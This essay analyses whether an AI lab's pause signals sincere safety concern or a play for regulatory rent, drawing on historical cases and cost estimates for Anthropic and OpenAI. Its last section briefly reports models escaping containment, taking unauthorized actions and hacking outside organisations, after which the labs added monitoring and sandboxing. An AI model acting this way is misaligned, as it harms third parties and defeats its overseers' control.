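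Arco wouldn't have needed much extra profit from the rules to justify its early losses. On 100,000 barrels a day, each extra cent of margin per gallon is worth about $15 million a year. If selling the cleaner fuels early made favourable rules 30 percentage points more likely, the rules had to be worth about $270 million to Arco to justify the $80 million it lost. That is about 1.7 cents a gallon indefinitely, at a discount rate of 10 percent. If the chance rose by only 10 points, the rules had to bring in about 5 cents a gallon.

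### How much the gasoline rules were worth

Brown (2011) estimated the effect of California's rules by comparing prices and market shares there with those in several control groups. Large companies that both refined and sold gasoline raised retail prices by more than the rules had added to costs, and they also took market share from other sellers. The retail gain was smaller than the rise in wholesale prices would suggest, so an estimate based on wholesale prices alone would exaggerate the rent. Denicolò also cites an earlier paper in which Brown found that the industry had become more concentrated.

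*Vertical Relationships and Competition in Retail Gasoline Markets* (Taylor, Kreisle and Zimmerman, 2007) reports that California had 32 refineries in 1991 and 25 in 1995, and that total capacity fell by about 13 percent. It also reports that the new rules drove out several small refineries in 1996, most of which had supplied independent stations. Some of the earlier closures might have happened without the rules. The board also gave small refiners two extra years to comply, which must have helped them a little.

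Arco doesn't seem to have used its stronger position to charge a lot more at the pump. Taylor and colleagues report that the company had followed a low-price strategy since 1982, and that in parts of 1996 its prices were below those of some independent stations. Its extra profit probably came from wider refining margins and larger sales. Since every large refiner that stayed in the market benefited, most of the profit from the rules went to companies that had fought them and given up nothing.

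Unocal stood to gain most from the California Air Resources Board's gasoline rules, and it had testified against them. It had been seeking a patent on gasoline with the properties the board later required. The FTC alleged that Unocal told the board its research was non-proprietary while pursuing the patent. A jury set a royalty of 5.75 cents a gallon on gasoline from major California refiners, according to the FTC (2005).

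The FTC estimated that Unocal's patents could cost California consumers over $500 million a year. If Unocal had collected that much for ten years, the income would have been worth about $3 billion at a 10 percent discount rate, a sixth of the $18 billion Chevron agreed to pay for the whole company in 2005. But the FTC approved the purchase only on the condition that Unocal stop enforcing the patents, so the rent disappeared. Unocal argued that a company hoping to profit from the rules wouldn't have opposed them. Whether or not that is right, its public position was a poor guide to who would gain from the rules.

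### Taxis, data protection and a law that never came

Taxi licence prices are probably the cleanest measure of what a protective rule is worth to incumbents. In 1937 New York City capped the number of yellow cabs by requiring each to have a permit called a medallion, which cost $10. Owners could sell their medallions, so the market price reflected what buyers thought the right to operate was worth. Medallions sold for about $200,000 in 2002 and more than $1 million in 2014. Then Uber and similar services, which the cap didn't cover, took many passengers. By 2018 medallions were selling for under $200,000. There were about 13,600 of them, so their combined value fell from more than $13 billion to less than $3 billion in about four years.

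A 2019 New York Times investigation by Brian Rosenthal found that reckless lending had inflated the peak price, so not all of it was rent. Most of the owners in 2014 hadn't got the rent for free either, because they had bought their medallions from somebody else. The cap mainly benefited people who held medallions while the price was rising, and drivers who bought at the peak with borrowed money lost heavily. In an industry with tradable licences, the first holders therefore have the most to gain from a cap.

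The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, produced a much smaller and shorter advantage. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg tracked the outside suppliers that more than 27,000 websites used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. A week after the law took effect, the websites were using 15 percent fewer suppliers. A standard index of market concentration, the sum of the squares of suppliers' market shares, had risen by 17 percent, mostly because Google and Facebook had gained share. By the end of the year the overall changes had faded, although they lasted in advertising. The study measured concentration rather than profit, so it shows the direction of any rent better than its size.

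A company can also make an early sacrifice and get no rent from it. By 2003 the aluminium producer Alcoa had cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 22.5 percent from their 1990 level. It supported a mandatory climate law, and one of its executives stressed that any such law should reward past cuts in allocating emission permits. Lyon cites Alcoa as a company that cut emissions voluntarily with its political strategy in mind. Congress never passed an economy-wide cap, so Alcoa never received the permits. The cuts may still have been worthwhile for other reasons, such as saving energy.

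| Rule | Who stood to gain | What the rent was worth | What they gave up first |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFC phase-out | DuPont and a few other large chemical companies | Substitutes at 5 to 10 times the old price, less a windfall tax and lost customers | A promise to leave a weak business, one or two percent of DuPont's sales |
| California gasoline standards | Arco and other large refiners | Retail prices rose more than costs | About $80 million by Arco, and nothing by the others |
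| Patents on that gasoline | Unocal | Up to about $500 million a year, then nothing | Nothing |
| New York taxi cap | Early medallion owners | A $10 permit reached $1 million, then fell below $200,000 | Nothing |
| GDPR | Google and Facebook | A 17 percent rise in concentration, mostly gone within months | Nothing |
| US climate cap | Alcoa | Nothing, as no law passed | A 22.5 percent cut in emissions |

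### How often firms have paid first

In three of these six cases, a company that stood to gain made a voluntary sacrifice first. DuPont and Arco each gave up a small fraction of a year's profit or sales, and Alcoa's cuts may have cost it little or nothing. Two of the three got the rule they wanted. In the other three cases the winners gave up nothing, and Unocal opposed the rules that would have enriched it. Protective rules can be worth billions, but companies rarely seem to give up much in advance to get them.

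There is no well-known case of a company halting its main line of development to win protection from competitors. The closest precedent came in 1974, when leading academic biologists asked colleagues to voluntarily postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The biologists were not trying to keep competitors out of a market. Federal safety guidelines followed two years later.

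Companies have usually had cheaper ways to get what they want, such as lobbying, campaign contributions and expert testimony, so a strategic company has little reason to make a sacrifice. If so, an AI lab that halted its main work for a long time would be doing something strategic companies rarely do, and its pause would be fairly good evidence of sincerity. A short pause that costs a small part of the company's value would be much weaker evidence, because DuPont and Arco both made sacrifices of about that size.

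But six cases can't give a reliable base rate, partly because nobody picked them at random. Economists and historians write about rules that passed and companies that won. If 100 companies made a voluntary sacrifice in the hope of favourable rules and only 5 got them, those 5 would become case studies and few people would hear about the other 95. Readers of the case studies would conclude that the strategy almost always works, when it fails 19 times out of 20. The DuPont and Arco cases therefore probably make q, the extra chance of regulation that a sacrifice brings, look larger than it usually is.

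A better estimate would start with all the voluntary sacrifices companies have made and count how many led to rules that helped them. There are partial lists. Denicolò mentions a survey of 42 voluntary environmental agreements in the United States, about a quarter of which were actions companies took on their own. He also cites a study of two American laws, on appliance efficiency and clean air, in which companies exceeded the old standards before Congress tightened them. But according to the study, it is hard to tell whether the companies were trying to influence the law or just preparing for it.

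Selection also works in the other direction, because studies of cynical companies miss the ones that pass for sincere. Much of what outsiders know about Arco's influence came out only because the FTC took another refiner to court and lawyers questioned officials under oath. Without such a lawsuit, a successful strategic sacrifice would look like public spirit. The record can therefore show that cynical sacrifices are rarely large enough to attract attention, but it can't rule out that some admired sacrifices were cynical.

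## Estimating the rent and the cost of a pause for a frontier lab

DuPont and Arco each put a small part of a large business at risk. A frontier lab that pauses delays nearly all of its future income, and any rules that followed would affect the same income. Both C, the cost of the pause, and R, the regulatory rent, could therefore run to hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic is the easiest lab to make estimates for because it listed its shares in November 2026 and had to publish its accounts. But nobody can look up q or R, so any estimate rests on assumptions that a reader may want to change.

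### Anthropic and OpenAI at the end of 2026

In August 2026, the latest figures for Anthropic were a $965 billion valuation from May and sales running at $65 billion a year, according to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* Both are now out of date. On November 18, the company priced its shares at $83 for the next day's listing, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). That is a "fully diluted" value, which includes shares the company may still have to issue. Without those shares, its market value at the same price was roughly $1.1 trillion. Market value had risen to $1.42 trillion by November 30, when the shares closed at $106.45, according to 정 (2026), in *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*.

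Anthropic's revenue was nearly $4.6 billion in all of 2025 and $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026). It reached $17 billion in the third quarter, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026). Revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, according to Franzen's *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (2026), so quarterly growth slowed from about 140 percent in the second quarter to 48 percent in the third.

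The company roughly breaks even, with an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. Its much larger net losses, $80.7 billion in the first half and $23.3 billion in the third quarter, came mostly from non-cash accounting charges that grew as the company's valuation rose.

Anthropic also has a great deal of money. It had $131 billion on hand before the listing, according to Mowshowitz's commentary on the prospectus, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). Anthropic (2026) then announced that it had sold 1.127 billion shares at $83, for a total of $93.5 billion. The $81 billion that Ortutay reported left out extra shares that the banks running the sale had an option to buy. A private sale to Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and other business partners brought the total for both sales to $119.5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026).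 Anthropic therefore has up to $250 billion, or somewhat less if existing shareholders were among the sellers.

OpenAI is still private, and its figures are less certain. EconoTimes reported that its operating loss was 24 times Anthropic's, which would be about $14 billion in one quarter, and warned that the two companies' accounting differs.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation | $1.42 trillion on the stock market | $1.25 trillion, a reduced target for private investors |
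| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Annual pace of revenue | About $68 billion (four times the third quarter) | About $50 billion, flat from September to November |
| Operating loss, third quarter | $0.6 billion | About $14 billion |

### What a pause would cost

A lab that pauses keeps selling its existing models, so at first it mainly loses growth. Suppose Anthropic's revenue would otherwise double over the next year, which is much slower than its growth in 2026. If a pause froze revenue for a month before growth resumed, the company would lose about $6 billion in sales that year. A three-month freeze would cost $15 billion and a twelve-month freeze $33 billion. If revenue would instead have kept growing at 48 percent a quarter, the twelve-month freeze would cost $107 billion.

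Most of the damage from a pause comes after the first year, because shareholders have paid for profits that are mostly far off. On November 27, the last trading day before Anthropic announced its delay, the company's market value was about $1.23 trillion. Subtracting its cash leaves roughly $1 trillion as the value of future profits. If a pause only delayed those profits, the cost would be the interest lost by waiting. At 15 percent a year, that is $12 billion for a one-month pause, $34 billion for three months and $130 billion for twelve.

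Idle computers would add less to the cost of a pause than the size of Anthropic's commitments suggests. The company has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing power, and $70 billion of it falls due before September 2027. It owes that money, about $6 billion a month, whether or not it trains anything. But The Straits Times attributed the company's third-quarter operating loss to the price of short-term computing capacity, and a company that is short of computers can use the ones a pause frees up to serve customers. This would work less well in a long pause, because new capacity would keep arriving while the models got older and customers left.

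Losing ground to rivals is the largest cost and the hardest to estimate. The leading American labs are so close together that a three-month pause could erase the leader's advantage. Anthropic has 55 percent of what businesses spend on building language models into their own software, nearly twice OpenAI's share, according to EconoTimes. Its typical customer spends about nine times as much as a year ago, and customers who can raise their spending that quickly can probably move it to a rival quickly too. Anthropic also told investors that it would lose to rivals if it didn't use its AI to build better AI, on Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus. A pause that stopped this work would set the company back by more than the length of the pause.

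As a guess, a one-month pause might permanently cost a lab in Anthropic's position 5 percent of its future profits, a three-month pause 15 percent, and a one-year pause 50 percent. The last column of the table combines these losses with the cost of delay.

| Length of pause | Sales lost in the first year | Cost if profits only arrive later | Cost if customers also leave for good |
|---|---|---|---|
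| 1 month | $6 billion | $12 billion | $60 billion |
| 3 months | $15 billion | $34 billion | $180 billion |
| 12 months | $33 billion | $130 billion | $570 billion |

If all the leading labs paused together, the cost would be close to the third column, because customers would have nowhere better to go. The cost also depends on what the lab stops. Anthropic's November delay of at least six weeks held up one model while other work continued. The company also began moving more than 100 people from its model-building teams to safety and security, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. On the same assumptions, a six-week pause would cost between $17 billion and $90 billion, and a partial halt like this one is probably near the bottom of that range.

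### How much Anthropic could afford to lose

A, the largest loss the lab can survive, depends on whether it can pay its bills and whether those in charge can keep control. Anthropic could pay its bills through a year without growth, because revenue of $68 billion would roughly cover its current costs and it would still have most of its $250 billion. After that, if the remaining $825 billion in commitments falls due evenly over six years, Anthropic will owe about $137 billion a year, twice its current revenue. Without growth, it would run out of cash in about three years unless it resold some of the capacity or renegotiated the contracts.

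Outside shareholders would find it hard to stop a pause at Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters. A trust whose members have no financial stake can appoint a majority of the board. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also by law weigh its stated public purpose against its shareholders' financial interests. The founders could therefore pause and let the share price fall, but they would still need to keep their employees, many of whom own shares.

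A cautious estimate of A is the $250 billion in cash. A more generous estimate is about $600 billion, half the company's market value before the delay. It assumes that a lab could carry on if it kept the other half of its value, had cash in the bank and was still run by its founders. With $600 billion, Anthropic could just afford a twelve-month solo pause at the upper cost of $570 billion. With $250 billion, it could afford three months but not twelve.

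### What licensing would be worth

Licensing creates a rent only if it removes competition that a lab would otherwise face. A few American companies already build the strongest models, and none of them would have much trouble getting a licence. Anthropic would still compete with OpenAI, Google and Meta, and all four would share any gain from keeping others out. The rent therefore depends on which companies are excluded and how strong they would have been as competitors.

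Four cases give a sense of the range, starting from future profits worth $1 trillion to Anthropic today.

| Effect of licensing | Rise in Anthropic's future profits | R |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps out newcomers that would have taken a twentieth of the market | 5% | $50 billion |
| Lets licensed labs charge 5% more | 17% | $170 billion |
| Leaves five equal sellers instead of six | 36% | $360 billion |
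| Leaves three equal sellers instead of five | 125% | $1.25 trillion |

The second case assumes that Anthropic will eventually keep 30 cents of each dollar of sales as profit. A 5-cent price increase then raises profit from 30 cents to 35 if customers don't buy less. The last two cases use the same kind of market as Denicolò's example, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price adjusts. With *n* identical firms, each firm's profit is proportional to 1/(*n* + 1)², so going from five firms to three multiplies it by 36/16.

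The $1.25 trillion case is unlikely because the law would have to shut out two companies as strong as Anthropic, and the obvious candidates include Google and Meta, which have money and large legal teams. The $360 billion case assumes that the excluded firm would have been as strong as the others. A newcomer two years behind would have taken less business, so excluding it would be worth less.

Chinese labs are a more realistic target. They release models whose weights (the settings a model learns in training) anyone can download. The best of these models trail the leading American ones by months and cost much less to use. The Straits Times named cheaper models, many of them Chinese, among the reasons Anthropic's growth slowed. A law that barred American businesses from using Chinese models could support prices in the United States, as in the second case, but would do little to support them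 in other countries. Amodei has also said he wants rules that leave room for open-weights models.

Rules that slow frontier development would also reduce the rent. Amodei's outline includes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a lab can use a much stronger model to help build the next one. If this wait delayed the whole industry's profits by three months once, it would cost Anthropic about $34 billion. If every new model brought such a delay, the total loss could cancel the first two rents in the table. Ortutay reports that the law would also let the government block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, which amounts to a licence for the most capable models only. Kahn quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies "while *advantaging* smaller competitors", and several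 of the laws it has backed exempt smaller firms.

David Sacks, an investor and former White House adviser on AI, calls Amodei's strategy regulatory capture. He also argues that a licensing agency would handicap American labs against China. The second argument weakens the first, because the further American labs fall behind Chinese ones, the less an American licence is worth. A rent between zero and $360 billion seems plausible for Anthropic, with the lower half of that range more likely under a law like the one Amodei has outlined.

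### When the government uses the licence against the lab

A government that can grant a licence can also withhold it. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes a June 2026 executive order that set up a "voluntary framework" giving the government access to the strongest models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly did not require a licence. On June 12, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and the company could not restore them until July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. According to Lawfare, labs now face a licensing system in practice.

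The withdrawal probably cost Anthropic little in direct sales. The company was earning roughly $150 million a day that summer, so losing every sale for the 19 days would have cost it about $3 billion. Its older models stayed on sale, so the real loss was presumably much smaller. Its annualized revenue still rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion by August. Growth did slow in the third quarter, but Mowshowitz attributes that mainly to competitors' models improving relative to Anthropic's, and also mentions customers' concerns about data retention and a possible summer lull.

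The damage to trust may last longer. According to Kahn, the June episode was part of the reason the British government began to examine how losing access to American models would affect the country's economy and security. Foreign customers who fear that Washington could switch off a supplier will keep a second one, possibly Chinese.

Anthropic also has reasons to fear a regulator with power over its products. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose. The Department of War then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a district court found in August that the government's actions were retaliatory, but that a divided appeals court upheld the designation in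 September. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

A strategic lab would have to subtract this risk from the rent. Suppose there is a one in five chance that a hostile administration would use its licensing power to destroy 30 percent of Anthropic's future profits, or $300 billion. The expected loss is $60 billion. If the lab collected the rent only when this didn't happen, the $360 billion case would be worth $228 billion, the $170 billion case $76 billion and the $50 billion case minus $20 billion. On those numbers, a cynical Anthropic would want to keep out of a weak licensing scheme.

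The June withdrawal could also give a lab a reason to want a statute other than shutting out competitors. If the government can already hold back a model at short notice, a law with fixed tests and deadlines would at least make its decisions predictable. A strategic lab would count that benefit too, and outsiders would struggle to distinguish it from a rent.

### How large the rent must be for a cynical pause to pay

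Mimicry is profitable when qR is greater than C, so a pause has to raise the chance of licensing by more than C/R. The table gives this break-even rise in percentage points for each pause and each rent. "Never" means the pause costs more than the rent, so it would lose money even if it made licensing certain.

| Pause and cost | R = $50 billion | R = $170 billion | R = $360 billion | R = $1.25 trillion |
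|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month, $12 billion | 24 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 month, $60 billion | never | 35 | 17 | 5 |
| 3 months, $34 billion | 68 | 20 | 9 | 3 |
| 3 months, $180 billion | never | never | 50 | 14 |
| 12 months, $130 billion | never | 76 | 36 | 10 |
| 12 months, $570 billion | never | never | never | 46 |

Only the rise in the chance of a law that the pause itself causes matters here. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, noted that when Anthropic announced its delay, power in Washington was about to shift and calls for new restrictions on AI were already growing. Much of the chance of a law therefore had nothing to do with the delay. A few weeks' pause by one lab might add a few percentage points, and I would be surprised if it added ten.

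If a one-month pause costs $12 billion and raises the chance of licensing by a few percentage points, it roughly breaks even with a rent of $360 billion. A strategic lab might or might not make that pause, so it would be weak evidence of the lab's motive. If the same pause costs $60 billion, imitation is profitable only if the rent is $1.25 trillion, which is unlikely. Even with a rent of $360 billion, a three-month solo pause that drives customers away would have to raise the chance of licensing by 50 points to break even, so it would be good evidence of sincerity. The twelve-month figures understate how hard a year's pause is to fake because they hold the rent fixed, although a lab that fell a year behind might not get a licence at all.

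A pause that a lab can afford will fail to separate sincere labs from cynical ones only if qR is at least A, where R is the rent and A is the largest loss the lab can survive. With a rent of $1.25 trillion, the rise q must be at least 20 percentage points if Anthropic can survive a loss of $250 billion, and at least 48 points if it can survive $600 billion. With a rent of $360 billion, q must be at least 69 points if Anthropic can survive a loss of $250 billion, and no rise is large enough if it can survive $600 billion.

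The break-even points are much the same for OpenAI, because the cost of delay and the rent both scale with a lab's value. A one-month delay costs about 1.2 percent of future profits and shutting out a sixth equal seller adds 36 percent, so a one-month pause has to raise the chance of licensing by about 3 percentage points whichever lab makes it. But OpenAI can afford much less. At about $14 billion a quarter, its operating losses would come to $55 billion over a year with no growth. It also buys more of its own chips and servers than Anthropic does, and it has already had to lower the valuation it is asking investors to accept. Unless investors would fund a long pause, a sincere OpenAI could make only short ones, which are the easiest for a strategic lab to copy.

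### The $200 billion loss in a fictional pause

In the short story posted on the forum LessWrong in the spring of 2026, Anthropic's pause has no end date. Analysts expect the company's value to fall by 50 to 70 percent, or $150 billion to $250 billion, if trading in its shares resumes. One character argues that nobody would accept a loss that size for publicity. A reader who sketched a more realistic version guessed that the company would lose about $2 billion in value a day.

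The reader's guess of $2 billion a day comes to $60 billion for one month and $180 billion for three, the same as the upper estimates above. The match is partly coincidence, because Anthropic was then worth $380 billion, about a quarter of its value now. At that rate, the company would have lost all its value in about six months, so the rate could only apply to the early weeks of a pause.

A $200 billion loss rules out an advertising stunt but not a bid for licensing, because the expected rent could offset the loss. If the pause raised the chance of licensing by 20 points, the rent would have to exceed $1 trillion for the pause to be profitable, almost three times what the company was worth. If licensing cut the field from five equal sellers to three, it would have been worth about $475 billion to Anthropic at that valuation, and the pause would have to raise the chance by 42 points. In the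 story, the pause brings a bill to halt data centre construction three more sponsors in the Senate and five in the House, which falls far short of that. The story's inference therefore holds up fairly well, though it is not unreasonable for a sceptic in the story to call the pause a play for regulatory capture.

The inference is stronger still if the $200 billion is a fall in market value, because the price investors would pay for Anthropic would already include any rent they expected from licensing. A fall of $200 billion would then mean that they put the cost of pausing $200 billion above the expected rent. But no shares change hands in the story, so the figure is only analysts' guess. The story's rumours of failing safety measures would also lower the company's value whether or not it paused, and that part of the loss is not a cost of pausing.

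### Share prices as a test

When a listed lab announces a pause, its market value should change by investors' estimate of qR − C, plus the effect of anything else they learn that day. The change doesn't include V, the value that a sincere lab puts on safety, because shareholders don't receive it. A rise that other news can't explain therefore suggests that a strategic lab would have paused too.

Anthropic's delay is the first real case. It was probably a surprise, because Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus a month earlier that the company wouldn't slow down on its own. The shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened on November 30 and finished the day up 15.86 percent, adding $190 billion to the company's value. Taken at face value, the rise means investors thought the delay was worth far more than it cost.

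That can't explain most of the rise. If the delay cost $17 billion and investors valued it at a net gain of $190 billion, they must have expected a rent worth $207 billion on average. Even if they thought a six-week delay would make licensing 10 percentage points more likely, licensing would have to be worth about $2.1 trillion to Anthropic, more than the whole company.

Other events may also have raised the share price. Reuters reported that Anthropic had found a weakness in an encryption method designed to withstand quantum computers, after a weekend of rumours about such a breakthrough. Investors may have read that as evidence of a very strong model. The shares were also recovering from a bad week. They had closed just over $97 on their first day, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026), then fallen below the $83 offer price, and 정 mentions bargain hunting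 as one likely reason for the rise. They had already gained about 11 percent on the Friday, before the announcement, according to *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (EconoTimes, 2026). Because the stock could move that much without a pause, its rise after the announcement doesn't precisely measure the pause's effect. Index funds may also have been buying, since Anthropic was joining several stock indexes around that time.

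The price is evidence against a very large cost. If investors had expected the six-week delay to cost $90 billion, with little prospect of a rent, they would have taken about 7 percent off the value, and the other news would have had to add 23 percent to produce the rise that followed. That is possible, but a small net cost fits better. 정 also reports the view that the delay made Anthropic look more trustworthy. A strategic lab could gain such trust from customers without any law.

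Investors reacted differently in September, when Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down and the heads of other labs backed him. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had listed shares then, so the evidence is indirect. On the next trading day, September 14, SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, fell 10 percent in Tokyo (凤凰网, *美科技领袖呼吁放缓AI开发，全球AI股普跌*, 2026). In New York, the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD closed down 3.3 percent and 4 percent (The News International, *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown*, 2026). Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta were up by between 1 and 2 percent that morning (Roytburg, *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*, 2026).

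The rise in Alphabet and Meta shares is consistent with investors thinking that a slowdown would protect the leaders. But Gil Luria, an analyst quoted by Roytburg, had a simpler explanation, that companies spending enormous sums on data centres could stop building them and keep the cash. They would gain this from a joint slowdown even without licensing. Luria also doubted that anyone was slowing down, since no lab had announced a halt to training. Another analyst, Dan Ives, argued that Meta and others would use the time to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic, which would hurt the labs that called for the slowdown. Oil had also climbed above $108 a barrel that day, the yield on ten-year government bonds had touched 5 percent and investors were expecting an interest rate rise, all of which hurt technology shares.

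A better test would compare the shares of several companies. If investors expect a pause to bring in licensing, the shares of other likely licence holders should rise with the pausing lab's, and the shares of companies that a licence would shut out, such as the Chinese lab Z.AI, should fall. Chipmakers' shares should also fall if investors also expect less training. On November 30 Alphabet rose 7.4 percent, which fits the pattern. But Nvidia gained 1.4 percent, the chipmaker Broadcom 3.8 percent and the memory maker Micron 6.7 percent, so investors don't seem to have expected a slowdown that day.

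## What AI labs have done and how it has been read

Anthropic's first major decision about pausing in 2026 made it less likely to pause alone. On February 24, it withdrew a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary rules it has published since 2023 for handling catastrophic risks from its models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company had originally promised to pause development and deployment, whatever other labs did, if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

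Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the steps the company expects to take whatever its rivals do from the more ambitious ones it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to taking the ambitious steps alone because of a collective action problem. It argues that if one careful lab stopped while others carried on, the labs with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful lab would lose its ability to do safety research.

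Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. In the first, it has built a model able to compress two years of AI progress into one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have anything similar. It will then delay until it can make a strong case that the risks are contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures. Anthropic will then match those measures, delaying until it can. It does not promise to delay if a competitor without strong safety measures is close behind.

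A strategic lab would probably have made the same change. The old promise could one day have forced Anthropic to give up its position, whereas the new one lets it resume training before its lead runs out, while most of any regulatory rent remains. A sincere lab might also have made the change if it believed the world was safer with a careful company in front. Anthropic noted that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it wasn't escaping a pause that was already due, but nobody will now find out whether it would have kept the original promise.

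The same document recommends that third parties decide which frontier developers must submit risk analyses and whether those analyses are good enough. If a government made these decisions, the system would be close to licensing. So Anthropic dropped a promise that might have cost it money while recommending rules that might earn it some. A cynic would expect that combination, but so would anyone who takes the collective action problem seriously, because the usual solution to such a problem is a rule that binds everyone.

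### An offer to pause if others do

On June 1 Anthropic filed confidentially to go public. Three days later it published a post by Marina Favaro and co-founder Jack Clark on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design, build and train their own successors. They proposed a coordinated way to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. Many headlines described this as a call for a pause, but Favaro and Clark asked only for the option to pause. Clark told CNN afterwards that Anthropic would keep building its technology, and that the industry had a gas pedal but no brake.

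According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic's proposal depended on several well-funded labs in several countries stopping on the same terms, each able to check that the others had stopped. The company argued that a lab pausing alone would only change who led the field, because "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead".

Anthropic gave up almost nothing by making such a conditional offer. The Internet Governance Project, a research group that studies internet policy, doubted that other labs and governments would ever accept it. It argued that the main obstacle is getting rival states to commit to an institution that might take away their advantage, rather than designing ways to verify a pause. If that is right, Anthropic risked even less than it seemed to, because it was very unlikely to have to honour the offer.

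The evidence in the post also helped promote the company. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, and that engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. Favaro and Clark presented these figures as a warning, but an investor could read them as a forecast of growth. The Next Web reported that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9 and that it topped the major benchmarks.

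Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he didn't think it was "a genuine call to slow down" (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* was more generous, arguing that Clark was honest but that his concern kept conflicting with competitive pressure. Both views are hard to rule out, because a sincere lab and a strategic lab that was ahead would both have made this offer.

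### What the two labs stopped in the summer

After the escapes in July, both labs did stop some of their reinforcement learning, in which models practise on simulated tasks called environments. Anthropic also stopped some hacking tests.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on its newest models intended for release | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for unreleased models, and cybersecurity tests of those models |
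| For how long | Two weeks | Several weeks for the training, less for its own tests |
| Still on hold at the time of the announcement | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run, and many tasks involving its Astra model | Some high-risk environments |
| What continued | Smaller training runs and tests | Lower-risk training |
| Date of the announcement | August 18 | August 31 |

OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its new monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models does. This use of computing power will continue as long as the monitoring does, whereas the halt was temporary. OpenAI cited both the breach at Hugging Face and early signs that Astra, which had no part in that attack, might have reached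 the level of hacking ability that the company classes as critical.

A lab that cared only about profit had good reason to do the same. Delaying all of OpenAI's future profits by two weeks would cost it about $7 billion, using its $1.25 trillion valuation and a discount rate of 15 percent a year. The halt covered only part of its training, so the true cost was probably lower. If another escape would cost OpenAI 5 percent of its value, or about $62 billion, in lost customers, lawsuits and government intervention, a $7 billion halt would pay for itself by making another escape 12 percentage points less likely. A reduction of that size is a modest assumption, given that OpenAI's agents had already hacked five organisations.

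Fear of liability points the same way. A company whose models have already attacked outsiders will find it much harder to argue in court that it took reasonable care if it happens again. OpenAI was also under pressure from its staff. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, called the pause a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models, but said more researchers would have left without it. OpenAI had recently lost its head of ethics and its head of safety systems, among others. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) cites a source who described a lot of real concern among researchers at the labs. If a lab's staff are sincere and hard to replace, managers who are acting strategically may have to do what the staff want.

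The scope of the halts also fits damage control. OpenAI stopped its research models from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then restarted each task as engineers made it safe. Anthropic told Axios that its halts gave it time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the sealed environments in which models run (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). Both labs mainly stopped the work that had gone wrong and resumed most of it after fixing the problem. OpenAI went somewhat further by holding back its largest run until it had more evidence of alignment, though a company worried about a model with critical hacking skills might do that anyway.

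Rent-seeking explains the halts less well. A lab that pauses to influence lawmakers wants them to notice, yet OpenAI announced its two-week halt only after it had ended. Anthropic kept quiet for longer. On August 14, when its halt was probably under way or had just ended, it maintained that it didn't need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. It disclosed the halt on August 31, nearly two weeks after OpenAI announced its own. That delay is evidence against a publicity motive, but it doesn't show sincerity, because a company about to sell shares might prefer not to reveal that its training had gone wrong.

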